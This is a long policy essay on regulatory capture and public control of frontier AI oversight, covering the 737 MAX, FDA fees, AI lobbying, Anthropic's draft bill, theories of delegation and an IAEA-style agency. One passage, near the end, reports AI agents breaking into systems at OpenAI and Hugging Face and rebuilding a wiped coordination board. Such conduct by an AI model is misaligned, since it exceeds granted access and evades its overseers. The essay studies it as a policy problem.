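Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and it contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and that by November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91. A House committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software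 activated in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Four Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this, and the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of employees in such roles said they had perceived undue pressure.

Parts of the Boeing case meet Carpenter and Moss's test. The committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists' safety judgments at Boeing's urging, for example on protecting the rudder cables from engine debris. The software failure fits less well, because Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. A regulator can be defrauded without being captured, although the FAA made the fraud easier by giving Boeing so much of the work. Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and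 by forbidding companies to interfere with those employees.

The FDA's fees are a weaker case. In 2025, a company paid more than $4 million to apply for approval of a new drug that needed clinical data, and such fees cover about two-thirds of the agency's spending on human drugs. The company pays whether or not the FDA approves the drug, so an approval brings in no extra money. Industry has its influence every five years, when Congress has to renew the fees and the FDA negotiates its review deadlines with industry representatives.

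Congress's auditors reported in 2002 that companies had withdrawn, for safety reasons, about 3.1% of the drugs approved from 1985 to 1992 and 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after companies began paying fees to the FDA. With so few withdrawals, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. In a 2002 survey by the Health Department's inspector general, 18% of FDA reviewers said they had felt pressure to recommend approval despite their doubts. Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before an FDA review deadline were several times as likely to have serious safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed some of the data.

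The fees easily meet Stigler's test for capture, since drug companies gained from faster decisions. The fees as a whole don't meet Carpenter and Moss's test, because patients also gained from earlier access to drugs. The best candidate for capture is a limit that, for the first ten years, kept the agency from spending the fees on monitoring drugs already on sale. That limit suited companies more than patients, and Congress relaxed it in 2002 and 2007. An AI levy could avoid that mistake by paying to investigate released models as well as to review models before release.

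### Influence over AI policy

Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen mentioned companies setting the agenda, 13 advocacy, 10 influence over academic research and 9 companies' control of information. The experts worried most that companies would obtain weak rules, no rules or rules that overemphasized some goals. The study recorded the opinions of a small group before Congress had any serious bill on frontier AI, so it is better evidence of how companies might influence policy than of how much they did.

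Companies have spent much more since then. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic also spent about $3 million in 2025. Meta spent about $26 million, though its lobbying covered many subjects besides AI. Leading the Future, a political group whose main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored his state's frontier safety law. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports AI safeguards.

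These sums are evidence that companies acted deliberately, but not that the money changed a rule. The companies also disagree with one another, so legislators have more than one industry view to choose from. An incident in the autumn of 2026 is better evidence of an effect. Newsquawk (2026), citing Punchbowl's sources, reported that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were near agreement on a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. If that is right, one company could delay a bill with support from both parties, though it is unclear from this account whether Anthropic wanted a weaker bill or a stronger one.

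Staff also move between AI companies and the organisations that test their models. Paul Christiano led safety research at OpenAI, founded the group that the testing organisation METR grew out of, and then worked on AI safety for the US government. There is no public evidence that people like him, or the former company researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, have softened a finding. But a tester who wants to return to a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Cooling-off rules for former officials mainly restrict lobbying, so they wouldn't stop a government evaluator from taking a research job at a company she had just tested.

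Nguyen and colleagues point out that developers now give testers access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements. They also describe concerns about "composition drift" on boards like FINRA's, where public members can outnumber industry members and still develop conflicts of interest that pull the board away from public priorities. A legal majority of public members protects the public only if someone keeps checking what jobs those members hold.

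On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations and five individuals, including Bores, wrote to the Senate's leaders asking that "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards. The signatories of the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), ranged from Consumer Reports and Common Cause to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They also wanted compulsory independent audits and a federal law that let states add stricter rules, but they did not say which officials should write the standards. Under the three main bills of December 2026, officials in a department the President controls would write them, so the letter deals with companies' influence over the rules more fully than with the President's.

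### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices in confidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill's thresholds resembled those in the July text of the FRONTIER Act, but its mechanisms were different.

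| | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Need a Commerce Department licence | Register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Who can block a model | Commerce Secretary | A federal court, at Commerce's request |
| Who sets terms for evaluators | Commerce | Nobody; Commerce has no power to set standards |
| State law | Overrides state rules on audits, transparency and incident reports | Similar, and also stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

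*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports objections to the draft bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Under the draft, the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not also tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

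Suppose a model has a 5% chance of contributing to $10 billion in damage, an expected loss of $500 million, and blocking it for three months would cost its developer and users $300 million. A judge who compared the two losses would block the model. The draft explicitly required the judge to count the $300 million, but not to weigh it against the expected damage. The judge would still hear about the danger, because Commerce would have to prove it.

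Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put ideas the company had advocated since June into legislative language for a few offices, and did not contain everything the company wanted. He said the power to halt a model is substantial and Congress should guard against its abuse, but the bar for using it must not be so high that nobody does. He said the thresholds came from California law and it was probably time to reconsider them. He promised to revise the section on state law.

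In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quoted the reply at length and rejected most of it. Cimino had compared the court procedure to emergency orders over workplace safety. Mowshowitz answered that labour officials can get a temporary order against an imminent danger without first notifying the employer, and that mistakes with frontier AI may be permanent. He wanted officials to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards. The FAA already has this kind of power and used it in March 2019 to ground the 737 MAX by its own emergency order. Anthropic's draft therefore gave officials less power than the FAA has, although Anthropic's chief executive had held up that agency as an example to follow.

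The draft doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture because it never became policy. It is good evidence of an attempt to shape policy, but whether that attempt served the public is disputed. In June the government had cut off two of Anthropic's models without publishing its reasons, which gives any citizen a reason to want a judge involved and gives the company a private reason as well. Hashim read the draft as a firm's attempt to protect itself from a capricious executive branch, though he praised its provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research.

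On 30 November, Amodei published an essay that set out five principles for legislation and warned against trusting large technology companies to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). On 7 December he admitted that Anthropic should not have presented its draft as an apparently complete bill and that the draft's section on state law was too broad, according to a translation reproduced by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He said the company would support compulsory tests and audits, evaluators with access similar to an employee's, a waiting period to slow AI self-improvement, and federal rules that serve mainly as a minimum. Whether Anthropic lobbies for bills with these features in 2027 will be better evidence of its intentions than either the draft or the apology.

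Several of these proposals would override state law. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's June framework described the override in far more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors meant to replace state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the June draft of the Great American AI Act to be the best federal framework yet proposed, but worse than nothing as written because it displaced so many state laws. A single national standard can serve the public, since a developer cannot easily train a different model for each state. But an override that takes effect before the federal standard works is a warning sign of corrosive capture.

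### Secrecy, divided responsibility and blame

Capture is easier to hide when nobody outside an agency can check its decisions, but an agency that tests frontier models has to keep some things secret. Nguyen and colleagues note that its findings would themselves be national security secrets, and that it would become a prime target for foreign spies. Publishing exactly how a model helps someone grow a virus, for example, would be dangerous. But the same secrecy could hide a lenient review or a personal grudge.

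An agency could publish its decision and main reasons, and keep the dangerous details in an annex for officials with security clearance. Inspectors general could then check whether the public reasons matched the secret evidence. Congress created these internal watchdogs for most large departments in 1978, and they can demand an agency's records. But their protection from dismissal is limited. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the notice the law required. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate them. Inspectors general also investigate the agency rather than the developer, so they may never learn what a company left out of its submission.

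Dividing responsibility among agencies can also weaken oversight. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could choose among federal regulators, and in 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to one with a reputation for leniency. In 2026, several federal bodies shared oversight of frontier AI, and each could reasonably assume that another was examining a particular danger. A statute could require one named official to make and sign the decision, though that would concentrate lobbying on one person.

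Congress could also create a separate body to investigate failures. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates aircraft crashes and other transport accidents but does not write safety rules, so it can criticise the regulator freely. The Transportation Secretary must answer its recommendations within 90 days. In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security set up a Cyber Safety Review Board, modelled on the transport board, to investigate hacking. The department dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese hackers' break-ins at American telephone companies, and no statute prevented it from doing so. The July FRONTIER text would have required developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, but it gave the office receiving the reports no power to demand further documents. Even a strong investigator acts only after harm has occurred, which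 is too late for the worst disasters.

Courts can check an agency's decisions, but judges struggle with technical disputes. In a 1983 case about the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumptions on stored waste, the Supreme Court said that judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. A court that follows this approach will catch an official who gives no reasons, but may miss one who deliberately picked the most convenient estimate. Anthropic's draft instead gave Commerce no deference, which would leave judges to choose between the government's experts and the company's. The company usually has more experts and knows the model better. Judges can appoint their own experts, though they rarely do, and an expert on frontier models is likely to have worked for a developer.

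The July FRONTIER text would have required the Government Accountability Office to report each year on whether private verifiers remained independent of the developers. Such a report could show how much of each verifier's income came from one client and how often it gave a client an unfavorable result. The office can only recommend changes, so Congress or Commerce would have to make them. Its review also wouldn't cover the Commerce officials who license the verifiers, or lobbying of the Secretary.

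Politicians can use an agency to avoid blame. Olney's letter describes how a commission with little power lets legislators tell angry voters that somebody is dealing with the railways. Britain has a partial remedy for monetary policy. When inflation is more than a percentage point from its target, the governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the finance minister, who replies in public. The law could likewise require an AI regulator to publish an annual list of dangers it lacks the power to address, and a minister to answer by a fixed date. The minister could still send an empty reply, but could not later claim that nobody had warned the government.

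### Distance from politicians and from industry

Insulation might make industry capture worse. Carpenter and Moss argue that agencies often weaken their own rules because they have become more independent of the legislature, so voters never approve the change. The history of the Civil Aeronautics Board supports their argument. They consider it the American case that comes closest to full proof of capture, although evidence that the airlines deliberately caused the board's policies is still incomplete. Elected politicians ended the arrangement after a Senate subcommittee held hearings on the board in 1975. Congress voted in 1978 to deregulate airlines, and the board closed at the end of 1984.

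Yet the regulators in the Fukushima, Boeing and drug-fee cases all sat inside government departments, and none was an independent commission. Independence from politicians helps when the politicians side with the industry. Ministers did not protect Japan's nuclear agency from the utilities, because their own ministry wanted nuclear power to expand. After the accident, Japan moved nuclear safety to a new commission with legal independence.

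Companies also have a shorter route to a decision when the regulator is close to politicians. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, had advised the President on AI under ethics waivers that let him keep some investments, and his calls reportedly helped to delay Trump's AI order in May 2026. A company has to persuade at least three people to influence a five-member commission, but may need to persuade only the President to influence a Commerce Secretary.

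A President can also direct a regulator towards his own interests. Carpenter and Moss accept that interests other than industry can capture a regulator, and their test works here. An investigator would have to identify a public purpose in statute and a decision that departed from it, and find evidence that the President sought the departure for private or partisan reasons. That evidence would be hard to obtain for the June letter to Anthropic, because the government never published its reasons.

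A simple calculation shows when insulating an agency from politics reduces harm. Suppose the harm from a decision is the square of its distance from the right level of strictness. Suppose also that under close political control, industry pulls decisions one point towards leniency, and politics moves them three points towards strictness or leniency with equal chance. The average harm is 10. If industry pulls by two points in an insulated agency but politics moves decisions by only one, the average harm falls to 5. But if insulation lets industry pull by four points, with the political effect still at one, the average harm is 17, which is worse than under political control.

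Frontier AI has only a few developers, and they hold most of the expertise, so they could strongly influence the agency that regulates them. The agency's own staff, funding and legal right to examine models are therefore as important as its independence from the President. Another defence is a public advocate who sees the same evidence as the regulator and can challenge its decisions. In Texas, the Office of Public Insurance Counsel represents consumers before the state's insurance regulator. A similar advocate for AI would need security clearance and the right to see developers' test results. However, the governor of Texas appoints the insurance advocate, so this protection against industry also depends on a politician.

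## Whether delegation to experts counts as collective control

The public has collective control over something when people acting together can set its direction and can change or stop it. Philosophers and political scientists disagree about whether voters who hand decisions about frontier AI to experts still control those decisions.

### Citizens as editors

Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher at Princeton, thinks delegation to experts can count as collective control, and that some unelected bodies increase popular control. According to a summary published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, he distinguishes influence from control. Citizens have influence if their input makes some difference to what the government does, and control if they can also push the result in the direction they want. A protest might frighten a minister into a decision that the protesters like even less, which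 would be influence without control.

*Depoliticizing Democracy* (Pettit 2004) begins with the old rule that nobody should judge his own case. Legislators who draw their own electoral districts break this rule, so many countries give the job to an electoral commission. Parliament keeps ultimate control but does not direct the commission's work, and the commission must justify its decisions under guidelines that all parties have accepted. Pettit defends central banks on the same grounds, since a politician who sets interest rates has a personal stake in the next election.

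Pettit would extend the method to criminal sentencing. In the 1988 presidential campaign, George Bush attacked Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts, over a horrific crime a prisoner committed on temporary release. The state's crime figures compared well with those elsewhere, but politicians learned from the attack never to look lenient. He proposes a commission of experts and members of the public that would judge sentencing by all its effects, good and bad. AI policy is open to the same pressure. One murder planned with a chatbot's help could lead legislators to ban a model that prevents many more deaths than it causes.

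Where a small group with a lot at stake can out-lobby everyone else, Pettit suggests a deliberative poll, an idea from the political scientist James Fishkin. Organisers choose about 300 people at random, give them information and time to discuss it, then ask their opinions. Legislators could use such a poll to learn how much AI risk informed citizens would accept.

Pettit admits that his view depends on what democracy is for. If it exists to carry out the people's collective will through their representatives, every transfer of power to officials is a loss. But he doubts that a large population has a single will. Suppose, for example, that three equal groups disagree about a powerful model. The first prefers a ban, then a licence, then no rules. The second prefers a licence, then no rules, then a ban. The third prefers no rules, then a ban, then a licence, because it thinks a licence would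 protect big companies. Two of the three groups prefer a ban to a licence, two prefer a licence to no rules, and two prefer no rules to a ban, so whichever option an official chose, a majority would prefer another.

Pettit argues instead that democracy should make government follow the reasons people accept as relevant in public debate. Such reasons include "this would make life harder for people in rural areas" but not "this would give my group an advantage." Elections help find policies that these reasons support. They are worse at stopping policies that serve only a majority faction or well-connected insiders, so citizens also need ways to challenge decisions.

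Pettit compares citizens with newspaper editors, who can reject or change an article. Writers who expect this take more care, and the editor shares responsibility for whatever she lets through. Similarly, a regulator who knows that somebody may appeal has a reason to decide carefully. The people who hear appeals have to be independent of the politicians whose decisions they review, so Pettit counts courts, auditors and ombudsmen as parts of democracy. Pettit (2024) describes Australia as a democracy of this kind, with power spread among politicians, courts and relatively independent bodies. In *Dispersing Power within the State*, Pettit takes up the objection that spreading power weakens the people's control over the state.

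The comparison with editors works less well for AI approvals, because an editor reads the article before it appears. If an agency refuses a licence, the developer will know and will probably appeal. But if it wrongly approves a dangerous model on the basis of secret tests, nobody outside may know enough to object, so the public's silence would not mean that it agreed.

### Tucker's conditions

Paul Tucker is more wary of unelected power. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, he writes that representative democracy survives its failures because people can vote out a government they are angry with, without turning against the whole system. They cannot vote out the head of an independent agency, so if the agency fails badly, they may blame the system.

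Tucker thinks only the need for a believable commitment justifies insulating officials from politics. Expertise does not, because experts can publish their advice and leave the decision to a politician. Since nearly every part of government has trouble keeping promises, he adds further conditions, which Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints in full. He thinks the legislature should delegate to an independent agency only after wide public debate, and only if all seven conditions hold. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions.

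| Tucker's condition | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|
| Legislators can specify the goal | For narrow dangers, such as help with making a virus. Not for jobs or privacy |
| Public preferences are fairly stable and concern a major social cost | For mass-casualty weapons. Views on how fast AI should develop are less settled |
| Governments have trouble committing to a policy | Yes. A minister could approve a risky model before an election or ban a safe one after a scare |
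| Officials can expect their tools to work, and experts outside the agency can judge them | Doubtful. Safety methods are unreliable, and many of the experts work for developers |
| The agency makes no big choices about distribution, values or political power | Not if it weighs all the benefits and harms of a release. Possibly, if it applies a limit set in law |
| Legislators can oversee both the agency and the law behind it | Weakly. Few members know the subject, and much of the evidence is secret |
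| Society gives enough prestige to bind officials to the goal | Possibly. Scientists care about their reputations, though developers pay far more |

By these standards, an insulated office could test whether a model crosses a danger limit that Congress has written into law. But a commission with a general power to decide which models are good for the country would fail several of the standards, however expert its members were.

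Tucker says agencies should not be able to impose ruinous fines. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, fines for disobeying an emergency order could reach $10 million a day per violation. For a company with $5 billion in annual revenue, a year of maximum fines for one violation would cost 73% of that revenue. Blocking a company's only important model could do as much damage. An agency strong enough to control developers would therefore need powers that Tucker might prefer to leave with courts or elected officials.

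In *Unelected Power*, a lecture on his book of that name, Tucker (2018) also criticises how governments supervise banks. Supervisors cannot publish what they know about a bank's condition, because customers might panic and withdraw their money. Legislators therefore cannot judge the supervisors until a bank has failed. Tucker calls this a "trust us" regime and says it is inconsistent with democratic values. An agency that tested AI models for weapons knowledge would have to keep similar secrets, and a failure could be much worse than the loss of a bank.

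### Where a mandate comes from

Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, political scientists at Stockholm University, are mainly concerned with where a regulator's authority comes from. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2024), they argue that governance needs at least a minimum of democracy to be legitimate, even if its results are good.

*On the Normative Importance of the Distinction Between 'Governance of AI'* (Erman and Furendal, 2023) compares the EU's AI Act with Microsoft's principles for responsible AI. Both promise fairness, reliability and respect for people, in terms so vague that they are hard to tell apart. Microsoft's rules might even affect more people. But citizens can trace the AI Act back to governments and a parliament they elected, which they cannot do with Microsoft's principles.

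Erman and Furendal call a body "authorized" if citizens give it power directly, as they do when they elect a parliament. A "mandated" body gets its power from an authorized one and can pass some of it on to a more specialised body. They call this sequence a chain of legitimacy. The licensed auditors in the FRONTIER Act would have a chain running from voters to Congress, then the Commerce Department, then the auditor. The auditors that companies must hire under the September accord have a much weaker chain. Voters elected the President, but the companies joined voluntarily, and no legislature has given their auditors any authority.

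Technology companies can support democratic values by being open about their work, but Erman and Furendal say in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* that this does not entitle companies to decide on anyone else's behalf. A company that joins a regulatory process represents only itself, even if it sincerely tries to pass on the public's concerns. A private body can still receive a mandate. For example, the International Committee of the Red Cross monitors compliance with humanitarian law because states gave it that role in the Geneva Conventions.

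The Red Cross example helps the case for a FINRA for AI, since Congress could give such a body a similar mandate. The comparison is imperfect because AI companies would elect some of the governors in Thomas's design, whereas warring armies do not elect any of the committee's board. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) gives its lowest grade for legitimacy to private actors that exercise government-like power without democratic authorisation or accountability to the people affected. It also counts delegation to non-democratic actors as a significant weakness. A statute would raise Thomas's body above the lowest grade, but the industry's votes would keep it well below the highest.

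Erman and Furendal describe mandated bodies as making non-coercive administrative decisions and authorized bodies as making coercive rules. An agency that can shut down a model does not fit easily into this division. Their view seems to require the legislature to make the prohibition and the agency only to apply it. They would also let an AI system carry out tasks under a mandate, such as helping to decide welfare applications, but never let it become the ultimate source of political authority, even if it made better decisions than people. An agency could therefore use AI reviewers, as Caputo suggests, as long as people had set the aims.

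### When the mandate leaves the choice open

A chain of delegation from citizens to officials has little value if the instructions leave the decisions to the officials. Van ’t Klooster argues in *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy* that this often happens with central banks. Central bankers say that the law sets the goal and they choose only the tools. But Congress told the Federal Reserve to promote maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, without saying what to do when these conflict. The European Central Bank's secondary goals could in theory include "cultural and linguistic diversity".

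The choices left to expert agencies are large. After Britain voted in 2016 to leave the EU, the Bank of England expected inflation to exceed its target. It decided not to raise interest rates, arguing that doing so would raise unemployment by 250,000. After German reunification, the Bundesbank faced rising inflation and raised rates, which caused a deep recession. Both banks were supposed to keep prices stable, and officials at each decided how much unemployment to accept to achieve that.

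Van 't Klooster and Monnet (2024), in *Mandates are Never Narrow*, add that officials can ignore a new goal they dislike. Congress told the Fed to pursue full employment in 1977, and a few years later the Fed's campaign against inflation pushed unemployment to 11%. The Fed had a fair defense, since Congress had also told it to keep prices stable and inflation was very high. But this defense supports the argument, because the law did not rank the two goals and so left officials to choose between them.

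*The ECB, the Climate and the Interpretation of "Price Stability"* (Van't Klooster, 2021) uses the term "authorization gaps" for far-reaching choices that have no clear basis in a mandate. The American Interest's *Unelected Power* (2018) describes the same problem at a federal agency that has a single head and does not depend on Congress for its budget. The agency has to extend home ownership, keep risks low and protect the stability of the financial system, and a rule that makes loans easier to get can serve one of these goals at the expense of the others. Handing the choice to the agency moves this conflict there without settling it, though Congress may pretend otherwise.

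Tucker's lecture lists similar phrases in other American statutes, such as the duty to ensure that energy charges are "just and reasonable". The draft SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary, after testing, block a model that poses an unacceptable danger. The Secretary would therefore decide how much danger is acceptable, which is the main political question about frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage is more specific, but its auditors would still have to judge whether a model's benefits outweighed the remaining risk.

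*Independent Agencies, Distribution, and Legitimacy* (2019) points out that if officials could never make choices about values or distribution, governments would have to end the independence of central banks, because monetary policy has large effects on who gains and who loses. It considers this as undesirable as leaving those effects unchecked. Van 't Klooster takes a middle position, arguing that an elected government may hand over political choices if it can show that better policy outweighs its loss of control. He rejects the economist Paul Samuelson's view that elected governments must be able to reverse every decision by experts.

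Van 't Klooster and Monnet look for remedies in how officials interpret their mandates. They suggest that the European Parliament and national governments propose priorities among the European Central Bank's secondary goals, and that a new council collect outside views and supply independent expertise. None of these bodies could give the bank orders. An AI law could do something similar by requiring Congress to vote each year on the level of risk the regulator should accept. Congress might still choose a vague level, but voters could see which members had avoided the question.

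### Five tests of control

These arguments suggest five questions to ask about any arrangement for overseeing AI.

- **Did the public set the goal?** Tucker and van ’t Klooster both think a vague goal leaves the real decision to officials.
- **Do the decisions follow the goal?** Pettit's distinction between influence and control depends on this.
- **Can the public learn of decisions and contest them?** *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* argues that even the prospect of a public challenge keeps powerful bodies responsive.
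- **Can the public change or revoke the delegation in time?** Tucker (2020) defends independent central banks partly because the legislature can rewrite or withdraw their mandate. Downey's worry is that legislators will stop using such powers.
- **Can the regulator stop the companies it oversees?** If it can't, the public may control the regulator without controlling AI.

The table applies them to the Federal Reserve and to three ways of overseeing frontier models in the United States. The private body is the one Thomas designed.

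| | Federal Reserve | Commerce Department regulator | Supervised private body | Direct presidential control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public set the goal | Partly. Congress named the goals without ranking them, and the Fed chose its own 2% inflation target | Partly. A statute would name the dangers but could leave the acceptable level to the Secretary | Partly. A statute would limit it to catastrophic risk, but companies would help write the rules | Barely. Voters chose a President on many issues at once, and no law sets the goal |
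| Decisions follow it | Mostly. Anyone can compare inflation with the target | Uncertain. The President could order a different result | Partly. The President could not dismiss the board, but companies elect some of it | Not reliably. Policy changed repeatedly in 2026 without a stated standard |
| Public can learn and contest | Mostly. The Fed publishes votes and minutes, though citizens can rarely challenge a rate decision in court | Partly. The law could require reasons and court review, but some evidence would stay secret | Partly. Companies could appeal, while other people could mainly comment on draft rules | Mostly not. The government published neither the June letter to Anthropic nor its reasons |
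| Public can revoke in time | Mostly. The Fed can change course in weeks and Congress can change the law | Only while the developer can still withdraw the model | The same limit, and Congress would need a new law to replace the body | The same limit, and voters may wait four years to replace the President |
| Regulator can stop companies | Yes, for the banks it supervises | Yes, if a bill passes, for companies within reach of American law | Partly. Only the supervisor could suspend a released model | Partly. An export letter shut down two models, but the September accord has no penalties |

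The Commerce regulator does better than direct presidential control mainly because Congress would have written down its goal and procedures. If the President ignored them, a court or a journalist could point to the difference. The private body protects test results better but gives companies a formal say. None of the three AI arrangements does as well as the Fed, partly because money is easier to measure and mistakes in managing it are easier to correct.

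A regulator must also be willing to use its power to stop a company. Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, had concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but not the strongest one. In 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, take this as a warning for AI. They want every developer to name the person who can halt a model and to say whether anyone has used or tested that power.

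### Revoking a decision that cannot be undone

The power to revoke a delegation is useful only if the public can use it before the damage is permanent. A mistake by the Fed can hurt many people. Van ’t Klooster cites an estimate that raising interest rates by one percentage point cuts industrial production by 4.3% over two years. Some people who lose their jobs never recover their old income. But the Fed can lower rates at its next meeting, and Congress could order a different policy for the following decade. The public still controls the currency after a mistake, even though it cannot compensate everyone who was hurt.

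A frontier model can get beyond any government's control. Suppose a model would bring $1 billion of benefits a month for five years but has a 10% chance of also causing $20 billion of harm a month. If the public learns about the harm only after release and then tries to withdraw the model, the model's expected net value depends on how long the withdrawal takes.

| How the public can withdraw the model | Months until it is gone | Expected net value |
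|---|---|---|
| An agency orders the developer to cut off access | 4 | $46 billion |
| Voters elect a new Congress, which changes the law | 24 | $8 billion |
| Voters elect a new President, who gives the order | 48 | −$37 billion |
| Nobody can, because the developer published the weights | 60 | −$60 billion |

The model, the danger and the voters are the same in every row. The release stops being worthwhile if withdrawal takes more than about 28 months. An election can therefore be a good way to correct a bad interest-rate policy and still come too late for a bad AI approval.

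The example is simplified. Hospitals and banks would improve their defences, so the harm would probably shrink over time. But the damage might come all at once, as it would if the model helped someone start an epidemic, and then even the agency in the first row would act too late.

Someone has to notice a problem before anyone can order a response, and that takes time. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. In the meantime, the agents had broken into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face. When staff wiped the message board the agents had been using, the agents built another within days of the tests restarting. The engineers took about two months to understand the problem even with full access to their own company's systems. A public agency, and then the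 voters who oversee it, would usually learn later.

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest way to lose control of it, but a thief can also copy them. A model can explain a dangerous technique to thousands of people before its developer can stop it, and withdrawing the model won't remove that knowledge. If a developer has used a model to build its successor, withdrawing the first leaves the second in place. Withdrawing a model also causes more disruption as people come to depend on it. In June, the action against Anthropic disrupted every customer who had built a product on Fable 5. A government might hesitate to take similar action against a model that manages hospital records across the country.

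Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that for irreversible decisions, control exists only if somebody can prevent or limit the decision beforehand. They propose that developers publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it, and say in advance which checks must finish before the next step. The two numbers would show whether a company was starting new models before anyone had resolved the problems of the last one. They would not measure safety, because the length of a review does not determine its quality.

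The public can also keep its power to revoke by requiring releases in stages. If a developer first offers a model to a few hundred customers on its own computers, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, an order can still reach every copy. The law could let an agency approve hosted access by itself, but also require the consent of elected officials before a developer publishes the weights of a model above a set level of danger. Samuelson's principle, which van 't Klooster rejects for central banks in general, has more force here because elected officials can't reverse publication afterwards, so they can be responsible for it only by taking part in the decision.

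If elected officials had to consent to a release, someone whom voters chose would have accepted the risk in public. That would not make the release safe, because elected officials can approve a disaster too, and Tucker would add that officials under electoral pressure are the least likely to keep a promise to be strict. Blocking a release also does lasting harm, but a legislature can later allow a release it blocked, whereas it can't undo a release once copies have spread.

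### Whose control

The United States can give its own citizens some control over an AI regulator, but it gives very little to anyone else. When Anthropic disabled its two models in June 2026 after an American order, customers abroad lost access even though they had no vote for the government that issued the order. If an American regulator wrongly approves a model that helps someone start an epidemic, people in every country will be at risk. Erman and Furendal hold that those affected by decisions should have a say in them as equals. By that standard, even a perfectly democratic American agency would give most of the affected people no control.

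Many proposals for an international regulator copy the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments founded in 1957. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists the agency's main tasks as inspecting nuclear material and plants, writing safety standards for them, and promoting the peaceful use of nuclear technology. By Belfield's count, 178 of the UN's 193 members had joined.

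All the members meet once a year in a General Conference, where each has one vote. A 35-member Board of Governors makes most of the important decisions. The Board appoints a Director General for four years with the Conference's approval, and the staff may not take instructions from any government.

A country that has agreed to inspections first declares its nuclear material and where it keeps it. Inspectors compare the operator's records with what they can count, weigh and measure. They seal containers and install cameras so that they can tell on a later visit whether anyone has moved anything. They are looking for enough missing material to make a bomb, such as eight kilograms of plutonium. Many countries have also accepted a stricter agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites at short notice and take dust samples.

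Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency cannot close a reactor or seize anything. If they find a violation, the Director General reports it to the Board, which can refer the country to the UN Security Council. In December 2002 North Korea expelled the inspectors. The Board referred the case two months later, but the Council did not impose broad sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea had tested a bomb. The agency had detected the danger, but its members did not act in time to prevent the test.

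Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would write standards for frontier models, monitor whether countries and companies followed them, and share the benefits of AI. He expects it to grow in five stages. National institutes would test models, then pool their methods, and international summits would turn those methods into common standards. The new agency would then compare companies' published promises with independent findings, and finally try out inspections of data centres.

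The agency could do some of the monitoring remotely, perhaps by sending coded questions to a random sample of chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be running a secret training job. The agency would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was computing. Belfield would reinforce this monitoring with an agreement that only countries with certified rules could import the most advanced chips, much as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty supports the IAEA.

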